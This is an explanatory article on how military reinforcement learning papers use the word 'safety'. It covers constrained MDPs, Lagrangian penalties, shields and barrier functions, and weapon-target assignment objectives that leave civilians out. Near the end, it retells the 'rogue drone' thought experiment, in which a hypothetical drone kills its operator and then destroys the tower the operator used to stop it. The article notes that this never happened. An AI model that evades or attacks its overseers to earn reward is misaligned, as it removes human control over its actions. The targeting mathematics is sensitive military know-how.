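# What safety means in military reinforcement learning research on targeting, drone swarms and navigation

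## Reinforcement learning, its military uses and four meanings of safety

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program takes actions and receives a numerical score for each result. Over thousands or millions of attempts, training shifts the program towards actions that earn a high total. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) follows the method from the control mathematics of the 1950s through Atari games and Go to the training of language models. Military researchers use RL to decide which weapons should engage which targets, to coordinate groups of drones, and to get aircraft through enemy-defended airspace.

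Many papers on military reinforcement learning call their results safe, constrained or reliable. Those words may mean protecting a side's own pilots, protecting civilians on the ground, making a mission succeed more often, or only keeping training stable. The mathematics can look much the same in all four cases, so a reader has to work out from the details who or what is supposed to be safe.

### A delivery drone

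For example, a drone might have to carry a parcel across a city without hitting anything. The state is the information the drone has at each moment: its position and speed, its battery charge, its distance from nearby walls and the customer's address. An action is what the drone does next, such as turning left or slowing down. The policy is the learned rule, now usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. An episode is one flight, from take-off until the drone delivers the parcel, crashes or runs out of battery.

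The reward is the number that training maximizes. *Navigation in a Three-Dimensional Urban Flow using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a typical recipe for a drone among buildings. The drone earns reward in proportion to the distance it closes on its target. It loses reward near obstacles, with a penalty that rises exponentially as the gap shrinks, and a collision subtracts a fixed amount and ends the episode. What counts is the total over the whole flight, usually with later rewards weighted a little less:

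r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Because training maximizes the total reward, a good policy will fly the drone away from the customer for a while to get round a tower. For the same reason, anything the designers left out has no effect on the policy. If the reward covers walls and masts but nobody thought of pedestrians, and the simulated city has none, the drone won't learn to keep clear of people, however many thousands of flights it completes without a collision.

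Another weakness of putting penalties inside the reward is that it is hard to know beforehand what size of penalty will keep crashes to a tolerable number. Suppose a short cut saves time worth 10 points but ends in a crash on 5 flights in 100. If a crash loses 100 points in total, the expected loss is 5 points, and the best policy takes the short cut. If a crash loses 300 points, the expected loss is 15, and the best policy takes the longer route. In setting the penalty, the designer decides how much risk of a crash to accept for the time saved. Raising the penalty can also make training unstable. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a small drone in simulation to hover at changing points while obstacles moved around it. A standard learning algorithm with safety penalties in its reward reached a high score at the expense of safety, and its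 training became unstable when the researchers increased the penalties.

Designers therefore often keep a second number, the cost, separate from the reward. For the delivery drone, the cost might be 1 for a flight with a collision and 0 for any other flight. The violation rate is the share of flights with a cost of 1. The designer can state a limit on this rate directly, such as one flight in a thousand. This is the idea behind the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model of safe RL.

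Whether a concern is part of the reward or the cost matters in practice. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) include aircrew survival in both, but include a minimum fuel reserve and a ban on entering closed airspace only in the cost. They point out that a learner that uses only the reward gets information about fuel reserves and closed airspace only through side effects on its score.

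Almost all of this trial and error happens in a simulator, a program that computes what follows from each action. Bista explains that nobody can let a real drone crash thousands of times. Training in a simulator includes only the people, objects and accidents that somebody programmed into it.

### Three military problems

The oldest of the three problems is weapon-target assignment, or deciding which weapons engage which targets. Chinese and Korean papers often call it firepower allocation. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) describes the defensive version, in which a commander must pair interceptors with incoming threats within limits of geometry and time. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly and quickly, which is one reason researchers try learning instead. The offensive version has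 the same structure. *AI Fire Support Officer* (Lee, Eom and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean system that picks a type and quantity of ammunition for each friendly unit so that the damage to a target comes close to what the commander asked for.

Coordinating drones is more a problem of movement than of choice. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) reviews research on coordination before turning to defense against swarms. Batra and colleagues, for instance, trained policies that fly quadrotors in formation and in pursuit, and moved them from simulation to real hardware without retraining. Other groups simulate dogfights between drones or battles between swarms.

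Navigating defended airspace is similar to navigating a delivery drone around buildings, except that there is an opponent. The aircraft must avoid air-defense sites, whose range matters more than their physical structure. Some programs steer the aircraft from moment to moment. Bagci and colleagues' policy instead produces a complete strike plan in a single decision, and standing down is one of its options.

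Some of these programs advise people, and others control machines. Lee and colleagues' program makes recommendations to a commander, and Bagci and colleagues' program makes them to a planning staff; in both cases a person decides. The policies that fly quadrotors in formation control the aircraft directly. Autenrieb and Ostermann's system, which uses a language model instead of RL, also exercises direct control by passing its assignments straight to the interceptors' guidance.

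Palmas presents the program as a decision-support tool that would give human operators a ranked list of threats, not as a fully autonomous controller. In the simulator, though, the policy chooses a target for each defensive weapon at every step and no operator intervenes, so the published results measure the program acting alone. "Decision support" describes how Palmas intends people to use the software. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, doubt that such labels are very informative. A loitering munition (a drone that finds a target and crashes into it) may switch between human-authorized and AI-executed modes during a mission, and a program that only advises commanders can still influence a decision to kill.

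### Safe for whom

Bista warns against treating safety as a single concept and sorts its meanings by mathematical form, such as a limit on average cost, a limit on the probability of a violation, or a set of states that the system must never leave. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise describes safety as, typically, constraints on the program's behavior or on what happens in its environment. Neither classifies safety by who or what it protects. That distinction hardly matters for a delivery drone, since a collision is bad for the drone, the parcel and the passer-by alike. When the machine carries a weapon, however, what protects one may harm another, so four meanings of safety need separate names.

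- Own-force protection means that the side's own people and platforms survive. Bagci and colleagues, for example, count a mission as a violation if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive.
- Civilian protection means that people and objects protected by law come to no harm. Maathuis (2026), in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations based on SARSA and PPO Models*, for example, trains programs to classify military engagements with collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians, as part of the assessment.
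- Mission success means that the system completes its task reliably. Palmas, for example, writes of the "safety" of deploying RL on the strength of results that count damage to defended zones, time spent tracking drones and use of the available weapons.
- Training stability means that learning does not collapse or produce an erratic policy. Lee and colleagues, for example, call for a safer way of learning because wrong decisions in war are dangerous, and answer with an added imitation term that steadies the training process.

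The last example shows how easily one meaning of safety can shift into another. Lee and colleagues start from a danger to people, but their remedy concerns the behavior of a learning algorithm, which they train and test in simulation. This shift matters less in civilian work. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) lists unsafe exploration, unstable training and risky behavior together as faults of existing methods for flying drones, and a designer who wants fewer crashes has good reason to fix all three. But making a weapon's training more stable may not make the weapon less harmful to people.

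Civilian protection also differs from the other three meanings because the law of armed conflict spells out much of what it requires. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking that a target is military, choosing means that reduce incidental harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

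### Four questions for any paper

An abstract is a poor guide to which of these meanings a method serves. The specification of the learning problem is a better one, and nearly every paper prints it. Four questions bring out what matters:

1. Who appears in the state?
2. Who appears in the reward or the cost?
3. What ends an episode?
4. What does the results table count?

The method does not protect a person if the program has no information about them, nothing in training depends on what happens to them, and their death would neither stop a trial nor appear in the results.

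Palmas's paper is a good first case because it is clearly written. Fifty explosive drones attack an area with three circular zones, and four fixed weapons defend it. The state holds the drones' positions, status and estimated explosive power, and each weapon's aim and readiness, but it includes no people. Each strike on a zone subtracts the drone's explosive power times the value the designer gave that zone; otherwise the reward is zero. An episode ends when every drone has either hit something or been shot down. The main result is that the learned policy held average damage over 500 simulated attacks to 40.7% of the most the swarm could have done, compared with 52.1% for a hand-written rule.

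That is a real improvement in defending the zones, and people inside a zone might well benefit from it if whoever set the values had them in mind. The scoring does not count people outside the zones. A drone that comes down on open ground between two circles scores zero, the same as one destroyed in the air by a weapon. Falling debris and stray shots also score zero. The paper is about defense, and Palmas's introduction mentions civilian targets among the things that swarms threaten, but by the four questions the method provides mission success.

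Names of techniques can mislead in the same way. A mask is a rule that removes forbidden actions before the policy can choose them. Bagci and colleagues use one to block strike routes that would cross closed airspace. Palmas uses one only to shorten training. It stops the program from aiming at drones that are already down, and Palmas reports that learning became about ten times faster.

Including people in a model is weaker evidence that a system protects them than leaving them out is that it doesn't. A delivery drone's camera may pick out every pedestrian, but if its reward counts only parcels, nothing in the reward trains it to avoid them. Results can also measure something only indirectly related to harm. Maathuis tests two versions of the problem, with and without psychological harm as part of collateral damage, so civilians are part of the assessment, but the results measure how accurately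 the programs classify engagements. High accuracy would make such a program a more useful adviser, but whether fewer civilians come to harm depends on what a commander does with the advice.

The test covers only the model, and protection may come from people or systems outside it. An operator may reject a recommendation. A targeting staff may have removed a hospital from the target list before the program ran, and the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when, where and how force may be used, may forbid what the policy proposes. In the plans of Bagci and colleagues, closed airspace is entered as circles on a map, and somebody could have drawn those circles to keep aircraft away from a town. Errors can also come from outside the model. Lee and colleagues feed their assignment program from a separate image-recognition module, and the program treats each label as correct. The module's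 average precision was 99.99% on images from the same collection as its training data and 86.68% on images gathered by operational equipment. A paper that fails the four questions may therefore describe one part of a system that does protect civilians, but the evidence for that would have to come from the rest of the system.

Evidence of that kind is scarce because the open literature consists mostly of simulations. Lee and colleagues note that combat data are hard to collect and restricted by secrecy; their own training data come from rule-based programs playing through a military simulation. Even less is public about systems in service. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with publicly documented AI or uncrewed capabilities, and mark 14 of them as deployed. Their list gives each system's developer, country, use and status, but not the reward functions or state descriptions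 needed to answer the four questions. Classified programs may treat civilians with more or less care than the published papers do, and open simulation studies cannot show which.

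## How safe reinforcement learning enforces a limit

Giving a harm its own cost does nothing by itself. Training also needs a way to hold the cost down while the reward goes up. Researchers have several, and they differ a good deal in what they guarantee. Most of them start from the CMDP, which fits on one line:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. In the delivery drone example, a flight has a cost of 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise, so J_C is the violation rate (ignoring discounting), and d = 0.05 allows collisions on up to 5% of flights. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

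Eitan Altman set out the theory of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) in 1999, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* still describes the CMDP as the field's prevalent formalism. When a problem has few states and the odds of every outcome are known, linear programming finds the exact best policy within the limit. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, considers the reliance on known odds a primary weakness of the classical methods. People estimate the odds from past data and experience, with errors, so Varagapriya requires the limit to hold for the worst case within a range of possible odds. Reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to specify the odds, because the program learns from trials. But the trials usually come from a simulator with its own built-in odds, and a policy that stays within the limit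 there may exceed it in the real world wherever the simulator is wrong.

### Three readings of a 5% limit

Bagci and colleagues use a small example to show that "at most 5% violations" has more than one meaning. A planner must choose once among three options, which are the same in two equally likely contexts, A and B.

| Option | Expected reward | Violation rate in A | Violation rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
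| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Defer | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

With no limit, the planner takes the risky plan everywhere, earns 1.0 and violates in 60% of runs.

Suppose the 5% limit applies to the average over contexts, as in a CMDP. Using the cautious plan in both contexts then meets the limit, because the average violation rate is (0% + 10%) / 2 = 5%. The mean reward is (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.80. No other policy within the limit has a higher mean reward, because any use of the risky plan would have to be offset by deferrals, which would lose more reward than the risky plan gains.

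Now suppose the 5% limit applies to every decision. The cautious plan still passes in A, but in B it leads to a violation in 10% of runs, so the planner has to defer there. The mean reward falls to (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55, and the planner defers half the time.

A limit on the violation rate in every scenario falls between these two, with each context treated as a scenario. In B, the planner can choose at random between the cautious plan and deferral, with equal probability. This lowers the violation rate in B to 5% and the reward to 0.55, so the overall mean reward is 0.675. The planner can also fly the risky plan one time in twelve in A, since a twelfth of 60% is 5%, which raises the mean to about 0.68. A limit that holds in every scenario therefore still permits an occasional decision with a 60% chance of a violation.

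A policy that satisfies the per-decision limit also satisfies the per-scenario limit, and a policy that satisfies the per-scenario limit also satisfies the average, but the reverse doesn't hold. If context A is a flight over desert, context B is a flight over a town, and the cost counts harm to bystanders, the average limit lets the planner offset the risk to the town against the lack of bystanders in the desert. All the violations then happen in the town, at twice the stated limit. In the simulated missions of Bagci and colleagues, one method that constrained the average stayed within its overall budget but broke the limits in one scenario at nearly four times the permitted rate.

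A limit on the average cost can also fail to distinguish frequent minor harm from rare severe harm. If the cost is the number of people harmed, a budget of 0.05 per mission allows one person harmed in every 20 missions or 50 people harmed in one mission out of 1,000. Some researchers therefore limit a measure of the worst outcomes, such as the average cost over the worst few percent. The *Survey* notes that such limits often don't fit the linear structure of a CMDP and need specialized algorithms.

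### A fixed penalty

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to pick a weight w, subtract w times the cost from the reward, and train as usual. In the two-context example, the risky plan is then worth 1 − 0.6w in either context, the cautious plan is worth 0.8 in A and 0.8 − 0.1w in B, and deferral is worth 0.3. The planner chooses the risky plan in both contexts when w is below about 0.33, and the cautious plan in both when w is between 0.4 and 5. Above 5, it chooses the cautious plan in A and defers in B.

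A weight of 1 therefore gives the answer for a limit on the average, and a weight of 10 gives the answer for a limit on each decision. A designer without the table's numbers has to guess a weight, train, measure the violation rate and repeat.

Sometimes no penalty weight leads to the best policy within the limit. Suppose the average limit is 3% instead of 5%. The best policy is cautious in A, and in B it takes the cautious plan 60% of the time and defers the other 40%. This policy meets the limit exactly and earns a reward of 0.70. But any weight below 5 gives a violation rate of 5% or more, and any weight above 5 gives zero violations and a reward of only 0.55. At exactly 5, the cautious plan and deferral earn the same penalized reward in B, so nothing in that reward favors the 60/40 mix. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to replace fixed penalties with constraints in deep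 learning, proves that the same can happen in non-convex problems, the kind that neural networks pose. There may be no weight that leads to the best solution within the limit, in which case every weight either breaks the limit or is stricter than necessary and loses performance.

Even a very large penalty does not guarantee that the program will stay within the limit. Bista points out that the program's estimates may be poor in situations it has rarely encountered, and a penalty for a crash has no effect where the network fails to predict the crash.

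### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replace the fixed weight with one that training adjusts. The weight, written λ, is the Lagrange multiplier. The program works on

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

and alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then it changes λ according to the measured cost:

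λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_C(π) − d))

where β sets the size of the step. While the policy breaks the limit, λ rises. When there is room to spare, λ falls. Bista calls the multiplier a learned price of violating the constraint.

The two-context example shows how the method works when the limit on the average violation rate is 5%, λ starts at zero, β is 0.1, and the planner always finds the best policy for the current λ. For the first seven rounds, λ is too low to change the planner's choice, so it takes the risky plan in both contexts and violates 60% of the time. In the eighth round, λ reaches 0.385, and the planner switches to the cautious plan in A but keeps the risky plan in B, for an average rate of 30%. From the ninth round on, the planner is cautious in both contexts, the rate is exactly 5%, and λ stays at 0.41. λ never reaches 5, the value at which the planner would defer in B, because the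 average already meets the limit.

The theory behind this is strong. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) cites a proof that constrained RL has no duality gap under mild conditions, which means that the right penalty can work as well as imposing the limit directly. But the proof assumes that the program finds the best policy for each penalty. It doesn't guarantee that the program will stay within the limit while it learns, as the eight rounds of violations in the example show. In a simulator, those violations use only computer time, but a program that keeps learning after deployment would break the limit in the real world.

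The penalty λ can also fail to settle. With a 3% limit in the example, λ gradually rises to 5, the planner starts to defer in B, and the violation rate drops to zero. λ then falls back below 5, and the planner returns to the cautious plan. The violation rate averages 3% over many rounds, but no single round has a policy with that rate, so keeping the latest policy when training stops gives either 5% or 0%. Neural networks oscillate for more complicated reasons, including a penalty that adjusts too late to a change in behavior.

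Much recent work aims to reduce these swings. One group of researchers adapted a method from industrial controllers, so that λ depends on the current size of the violation, how fast it is changing, and the accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and shows that the earlier update rules are special cases of its own, though all its tests are in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the harder problem of using a second neural network to set a separate λ for each state. This would suit limits that have to hold locally and not just on average. However, it tends to make the swings worse, and the network can wrongly assign a high λ to safe states near a hazard. To counter this, the paper adds a term that responds to a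 violation immediately instead of waiting for λ to adjust.

### Constrained policy optimization

A multiplier corrects the policy after the policy has broken the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) introduced a method, CPO, that aims to keep every update within the limit. CPO runs the current policy, records the rewards and costs, and estimates how each action changes the total reward and cost expected under that policy. It then looks for the new policy with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and differ only slightly from the current policy.

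The second condition is needed because the predictions are accurate only for policies similar to the old one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that trials of the old policy alone can't show the true reward or cost of a new one. A new policy gets into situations that the old one rarely met, so the trials provide little data about them.

If the current policy is within the budget, the theory limits how far the next one can exceed it:

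J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest allowed difference between the two policies, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choices make in any single state, according to the old policy's estimates. With the ordinary values γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400. Even if ε is only 0.001, the new policy may exceed its budget by as much as 1.4, so the formula places no effective limit on a cost that is at most 1 per flight.

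Performance in practice can be much better than the worst case, and Achiam and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated control tasks that, in their words, "approximately" satisfied their constraints. The guarantee applies to the idealized update, but the practical algorithm replaces parts of that update with simpler formulas and finite samples. If no nearby policy meets the budget, the update temporarily ignores reward and only reduces the cost. The error term in the formula vanishes when an episode is a single decision, as in Bagci and colleagues' mission planner, because the choice can't change which situations come next. Sampling errors remain even then. CPO controls how the policy reaches the budget more carefully than a multiplier does, but the budget still applies to an average over contexts.

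### Masks and shields

Other methods restrict what the program can do without changing the learning rule. A mask gives forbidden actions a probability of zero. A shield, which is more general, checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces dangerous ones. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea of shields to 2018 work by Alshiekh and colleagues. It stresses that a shield acts both during learning and in later tests, so the program needn't break the limit to learn about it.

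Masking requires knowing which actions to forbid. Sometimes this is easy, as when a computer checks before take-off whether a planned route crosses a closed area on a map. Bagci and colleagues' mask, however, covers only the route of the main strike group. The aircraft sent ahead to attack air defenses may also stray into closed airspace, but that depends on how the mission unfolds and cannot be checked from the plan, so the policy has to learn from the cost to keep them out.

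When an action's consequences take several steps to appear, a shield needs a model to predict them. One approach searches an abstract model for every combination of state and action that could lead to a forbidden state, and blocks those combinations. Another learns to predict the next state and changes each action just enough to stay within bounds. The *Survey* reports that a safety layer of the second type had no violations during training on its test tasks. However, its guarantee is only as reliable as its predictions, and a shield cannot protect against an obstacle missing from its model.

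Words like "hard" need care for the same reason. Bagci and colleagues use a network layer called HardNet that, while active, prevents their policy from generating any plan outside an approved set. They warn that the policy can still break a limit. The learned risk model that defines the set may be wrong, and the set can include plans with a small predicted risk, which may occasionally go badly. During training, the program also deliberately flies some plans from outside the set, because it couldn't otherwise learn where the boundary should be.

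Shields can also be too cautious, and a violation rate won't show it. Suppose the planner in the two-context example has to learn the numbers in the table. To show with 95% confidence that the cautious plan causes a violation in at most 5% of runs in context A, it needs at least 59 trials in a row without a violation (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). A program that blocks every plan it hasn't shown to be safe never gets those trials. It defers in both contexts, earns 0.30 and has a perfect safety record. Bagci and colleagues point out that the record alone doesn't show whether a program is too cautious or has no acceptable plan available.

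### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions come from control theory and suit machines that must keep clear of something at every moment. The designer defines a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the machine is safe and negative when it isn't. For the delivery drone, h might be the distance to the nearest wall minus two meters. A common condition for a program that acts in steps is

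h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state), with η between 0 and 1.

If the drone has 10 meters to spare and η is 0.2, it must have at least 8 meters after the next step, then 6.4, then 5.12. It can approach the wall, but more and more slowly, and h never drops below zero. The policy proposes an action, and a filter enforces the inequality by passing on the closest action that satisfies it.

This method gives the strongest guarantee of any here. A drone that starts in the safe region stays in it at every step of every flight, but only under assumptions that the designer has to check individually. The drone must locate itself accurately, and the model that predicts its next state must account correctly for wind and braking. There must also always be a permitted action that satisfies the safety condition. There may be none if two obstacles close in from opposite sides or the motors are too weak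 to brake in time. Bista's textbook includes short teaching code for such a filter. The code tries a set of candidate actions and, if none passes, returns the policy's original action, which may violate the safety condition.

Using a barrier function doesn't always guarantee that a system stays within its limits. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) finds that researchers use barriers as a term in the reward, as a filter on actions, and as a constraint on training. In the reward, a barrier is another penalty that needs tuning, because it fails to prevent violations if set too low and makes the policy overly conservative if set too high. Readers who see "barrier function" in an abstract should therefore check where the barrier acts.

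Filters also affect what the policy learns. If the policy proposes flying into a wall and the filter steers the drone away, the program must record the result under the action the drone actually took. Bista warns that otherwise training credits outcomes to actions that never happened. A policy trained without a filter and given one only at deployment may never learn to avoid walls by itself, so its safety would depend on the filter working every time.

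### The cost can count anything

The mathematics is the same whatever counts as a violation. In the two-context example, a violation might mean that the plan injures a pedestrian, loses an aircraft or uses too many rounds of ammunition. In all three cases, the best policy earns 0.80 under the average reading and 0.55 under the per-decision reading, and a multiplier, a CPO update or a mask works in the same way. A barrier function can keep a drone away from a hospital or away from the missiles that defend a military base.

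Civilian researchers routinely use this freedom. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes states and actions as unsafe either for the robot or for elements of its environment, and the same equations cover both. The *Survey* says that costs may stand for unsafe behavior or resource use, and gives the example of a drone swarm in which a limit on radio traffic can act as a safety constraint. Varagapriya's opening example limits a factory owner's opportunity cost. These are all proper uses of a CMDP. But without checking what the cost measures, a reader cannot tell whether a statement such as "the policy satisfies its safety constraint" has anything to do with people.

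Even a cost that includes several harms may not protect against each of them. Bagci and colleagues' single cost covers aircraft losses, fuel reserves and closed airspace together, so a policy could use up its whole 5% on entering closed airspace and still pass. Separate budgets prevent that, but they require a decision about how much of each harm to allow. A Worldcrunch article on military AI ethics describes a collision-avoidance system that must choose between hitting a crewed military aircraft from its own side and hitting a private plane full of foreign civilians. Somebody has to decide beforehand which choice is right. In a Lagrangian method, that decision is made by setting the budgets, which determine the multipliers for the two harms. The ratio of the multipliers determines how much of one harm is traded for a reduction in the other. A budget can also be so generous that it never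 binds, in which case its multiplier is zero at the optimum and the constraint does nothing to reduce that harm further.

The algorithm doesn't account for a harm that isn't on the list. That harm may rise or fall as a side effect, and a limit on some other harm can make it worse. Suppose the cost in the two-context example counts only lost aircraft, and the risky plan harms bystanders in 2% of runs while the cautious plan harms them in 20%. Without a limit, the planner takes the risky plan. With a 5% limit on the average, it switches to the cautious plan everywhere. The algorithm has done what the designer asked, and the results table shows a large gain in safety because the violation rate drops from 60% to 5%, but harm to bystanders rises tenfold.

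A well-known story about a "rogue drone" has the same structure. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's summary, as Navy Times reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After training took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

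No such simulation took place. An Air Force spokesperson called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", and Hamilton said he had misspoken. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* quotes the society's correction, which adds that the thought experiment came from outside the military. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, but the story isn't evidence about any real system.

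The thought experiment is sound because the designers penalize killing the operator but not destroying the tower, so the best policy under those rewards attacks the tower. But a program could learn to do this only in a simulator that included an operator who can refuse, a tower that relays the refusal, and weapons that work against both. Palmas's simulation of defense against a swarm has none of these, and its weapons can aim only at incoming drones. If a model like that omits a harm, a program trained in it would take no account of that harm, but it would not learn to attack its operator.

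## Firepower allocation: what the objective counts

Weapon-target assignment shows clearly what a military program can leave out, because its objective fits on one line and researchers have used much the same one since the 1950s. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, a Polish paper on air defense, start from the classical version:

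minimize Σ_j V_j · Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

V_j is the value of target j, and p_ij is the probability that weapon i destroys it. x_ij is 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 otherwise. The product Π is the probability that target j survives every shot, assuming that shots succeed or fail independently. Multiplying this probability by the target's value and summing over all targets gives the total value expected to survive.

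### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose a commander has two weapons and two targets, worth 10 and 6. Each weapon has a 0.5 chance of destroying the target it fires at.

| Allocation | Left of the target worth 10 | Left of the target worth 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon on each | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Both on the first | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Both on the second | 10 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

Splitting the weapons is best because a second shot at the first target would lower the total by only 2.5, while a first shot at the second target lowers it by 3. If the second target were worth less than 5, both weapons should go to the first. The best allocation therefore depends heavily on the target values, which the formula takes as given.

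Holding fire never improves the result, because an extra shot can only lower the sum. This is true even without the rule in Pytlak and colleagues' basic version that every weapon must fire at something. Using one weapon on the first target and keeping the other leaves a sum of 11. Many papers therefore add a cost for each weapon used. In the example, a cost above 3 makes it best to keep the second weapon, and a cost above 5 makes it best to keep both. Pytlak and colleagues explain restraint in practice the same way: "No one fires everything they have for economic reasons." Holding fire here is a way to save ammunition, whereas in Bagci and colleagues' mission planner it is a response to risk.

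If the first target were next to an apartment block and the second in an empty field, the totals would still be 8, 8.5 and 11.5, because the sum leaves out both the residents and the commander's own troops. Of the four meanings of safety, the classical objective covers only mission success, although researchers could add a term that penalizes civilian harm or a limit that caps it.

A constraint on risk doesn't necessarily account for people near the target. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, extends the classical problem with limits on the risk that a target survives. Norkin adds them because some targets must be hit almost for certain, which a good average doesn't guarantee. Suppose the target worth 10 is allowed at most a 30% chance of survival. Splitting the weapons leaves it a 50% chance, so the commander has to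 fire both at it, and the total rises from 8 to 8.5. This limit has the same form as a safety constraint in a CMDP, but it concentrates more fire on one place, which makes things worse for anyone living next to that target.

### A Korean fire support program

Lee and colleagues' "AI fire support officer" chooses ammunition to match the damage a commander orders, making one allocation per episode. Its state covers the target's type, protection and combat strength, the damage ordered, and the ammunition that each of four friendly units has or can expect to receive. The reward is highest when the damage equals the order, and it falls twice as steeply for too little damage as for too much. The program also receives a fixed penalty if it breaks a rule about ammunition.

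Lee and colleagues tested the program on every combination of target and ordered damage. The result was within the permitted margin in 90.5% of cases. The rate was between 75% and 87% for other learning methods, and 57% and 66% for two conventional search methods.

The program also had to follow three rules about ammunition. One bars certain ammunition against certain targets (obeyed in 100% of cases), another gives certain ammunition priority against certain targets (98.4%), and the third restricts which ammunition each unit may use (97.9%). The rules are penalties in the reward rather than a mask that blocks forbidden actions, so the policy can still break them.

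Lee and colleagues present the 100% figure as evidence that the program avoids wasting resources, not that it protects civilians. An army might well ban certain ammunition to protect civilians, for example by forbidding an inaccurate shell against a target in a town. But the ban here can't depend on whether a target is in a town or a forest, because the state includes nothing about the target's surroundings.

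The penalty for excess damage covers only damage to the target. It may sometimes spare bystanders, since it discourages firing more than the order requires. The ammunition's lethal radius is used to calculate damage to the target, but a wide radius is not itself penalized. Two permitted allocations that do the same damage to the target therefore earn the same reward, even if one of them also destroys a neighboring house.

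The imitation term that Lee and colleagues add to make learning safer has a filter, so the program copies only earlier decisions with a reward above a threshold. The benefit is clearest when those decisions are of mixed quality. In that case, the program reached 81.6% with a spread of 4.5 points, while a method that imitates all the data reached 51.7% with a spread of 30.8 points. The smaller spread means that training was much more stable with the filter.

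The program seems unlikely to learn to spare civilians by imitating earlier decisions, because rule-based programs made those decisions and the filter selects them by the same reward that omits civilians. Records of real commanders' decisions could, in principle, teach a program concerns that nobody wrote into its reward, since they would reflect whatever care those commanders took to spare civilians.

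### Rewards for destroying targets

An early attempt to use RL for an attack had an even simpler reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023) trained a policy to distribute missiles among surface targets. The reward is the total value of the destroyed targets multiplied by a constant, with no deduction even for the cost of the missiles. In 30,000 simulated attacks, the policy's median score was 92% of a conventional optimizer's, and it took about 1.5 milliseconds to decide, compared with an average of two seconds for the optimizer.

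Every object on the ground in this simulation is a target. The simulated sensor reads a target's value as one class too high or too low 10% of the time. When Gaudet and colleagues doubled that error rate, the median score fell only slightly, from 13.05 to 12.81. The test shows that the policy copes with confusion between more and less valuable targets, but it provides no evidence about confusion between targets and other objects, such as buses.

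In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, a paper from Airbus and the German Army, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) warn that units in a combat simulation may put eliminating enemies ahead of other important tasks, such as avoiding casualties and completing objectives, if they are rewarded only for eliminations. They propose letting an operator change the program's priorities in plain language during a mission. Each priority still needs its own reward, however, so typing "protect civilians" would not work unless someone had already written a reward for it and trained the program on it.

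A paper's introduction can also claim benefits that its objective doesn't count. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), which comes partly from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, says that advanced allocation algorithms "minimize collateral damage and help prevent the inadvertent escalation of conflicts". The paper's own algorithm, which doesn't use RL, lets separate platforms bid for targets and resolve conflicting bids by exchanging messages. It minimizes the surviving value of the targets plus the cost of the weapons.

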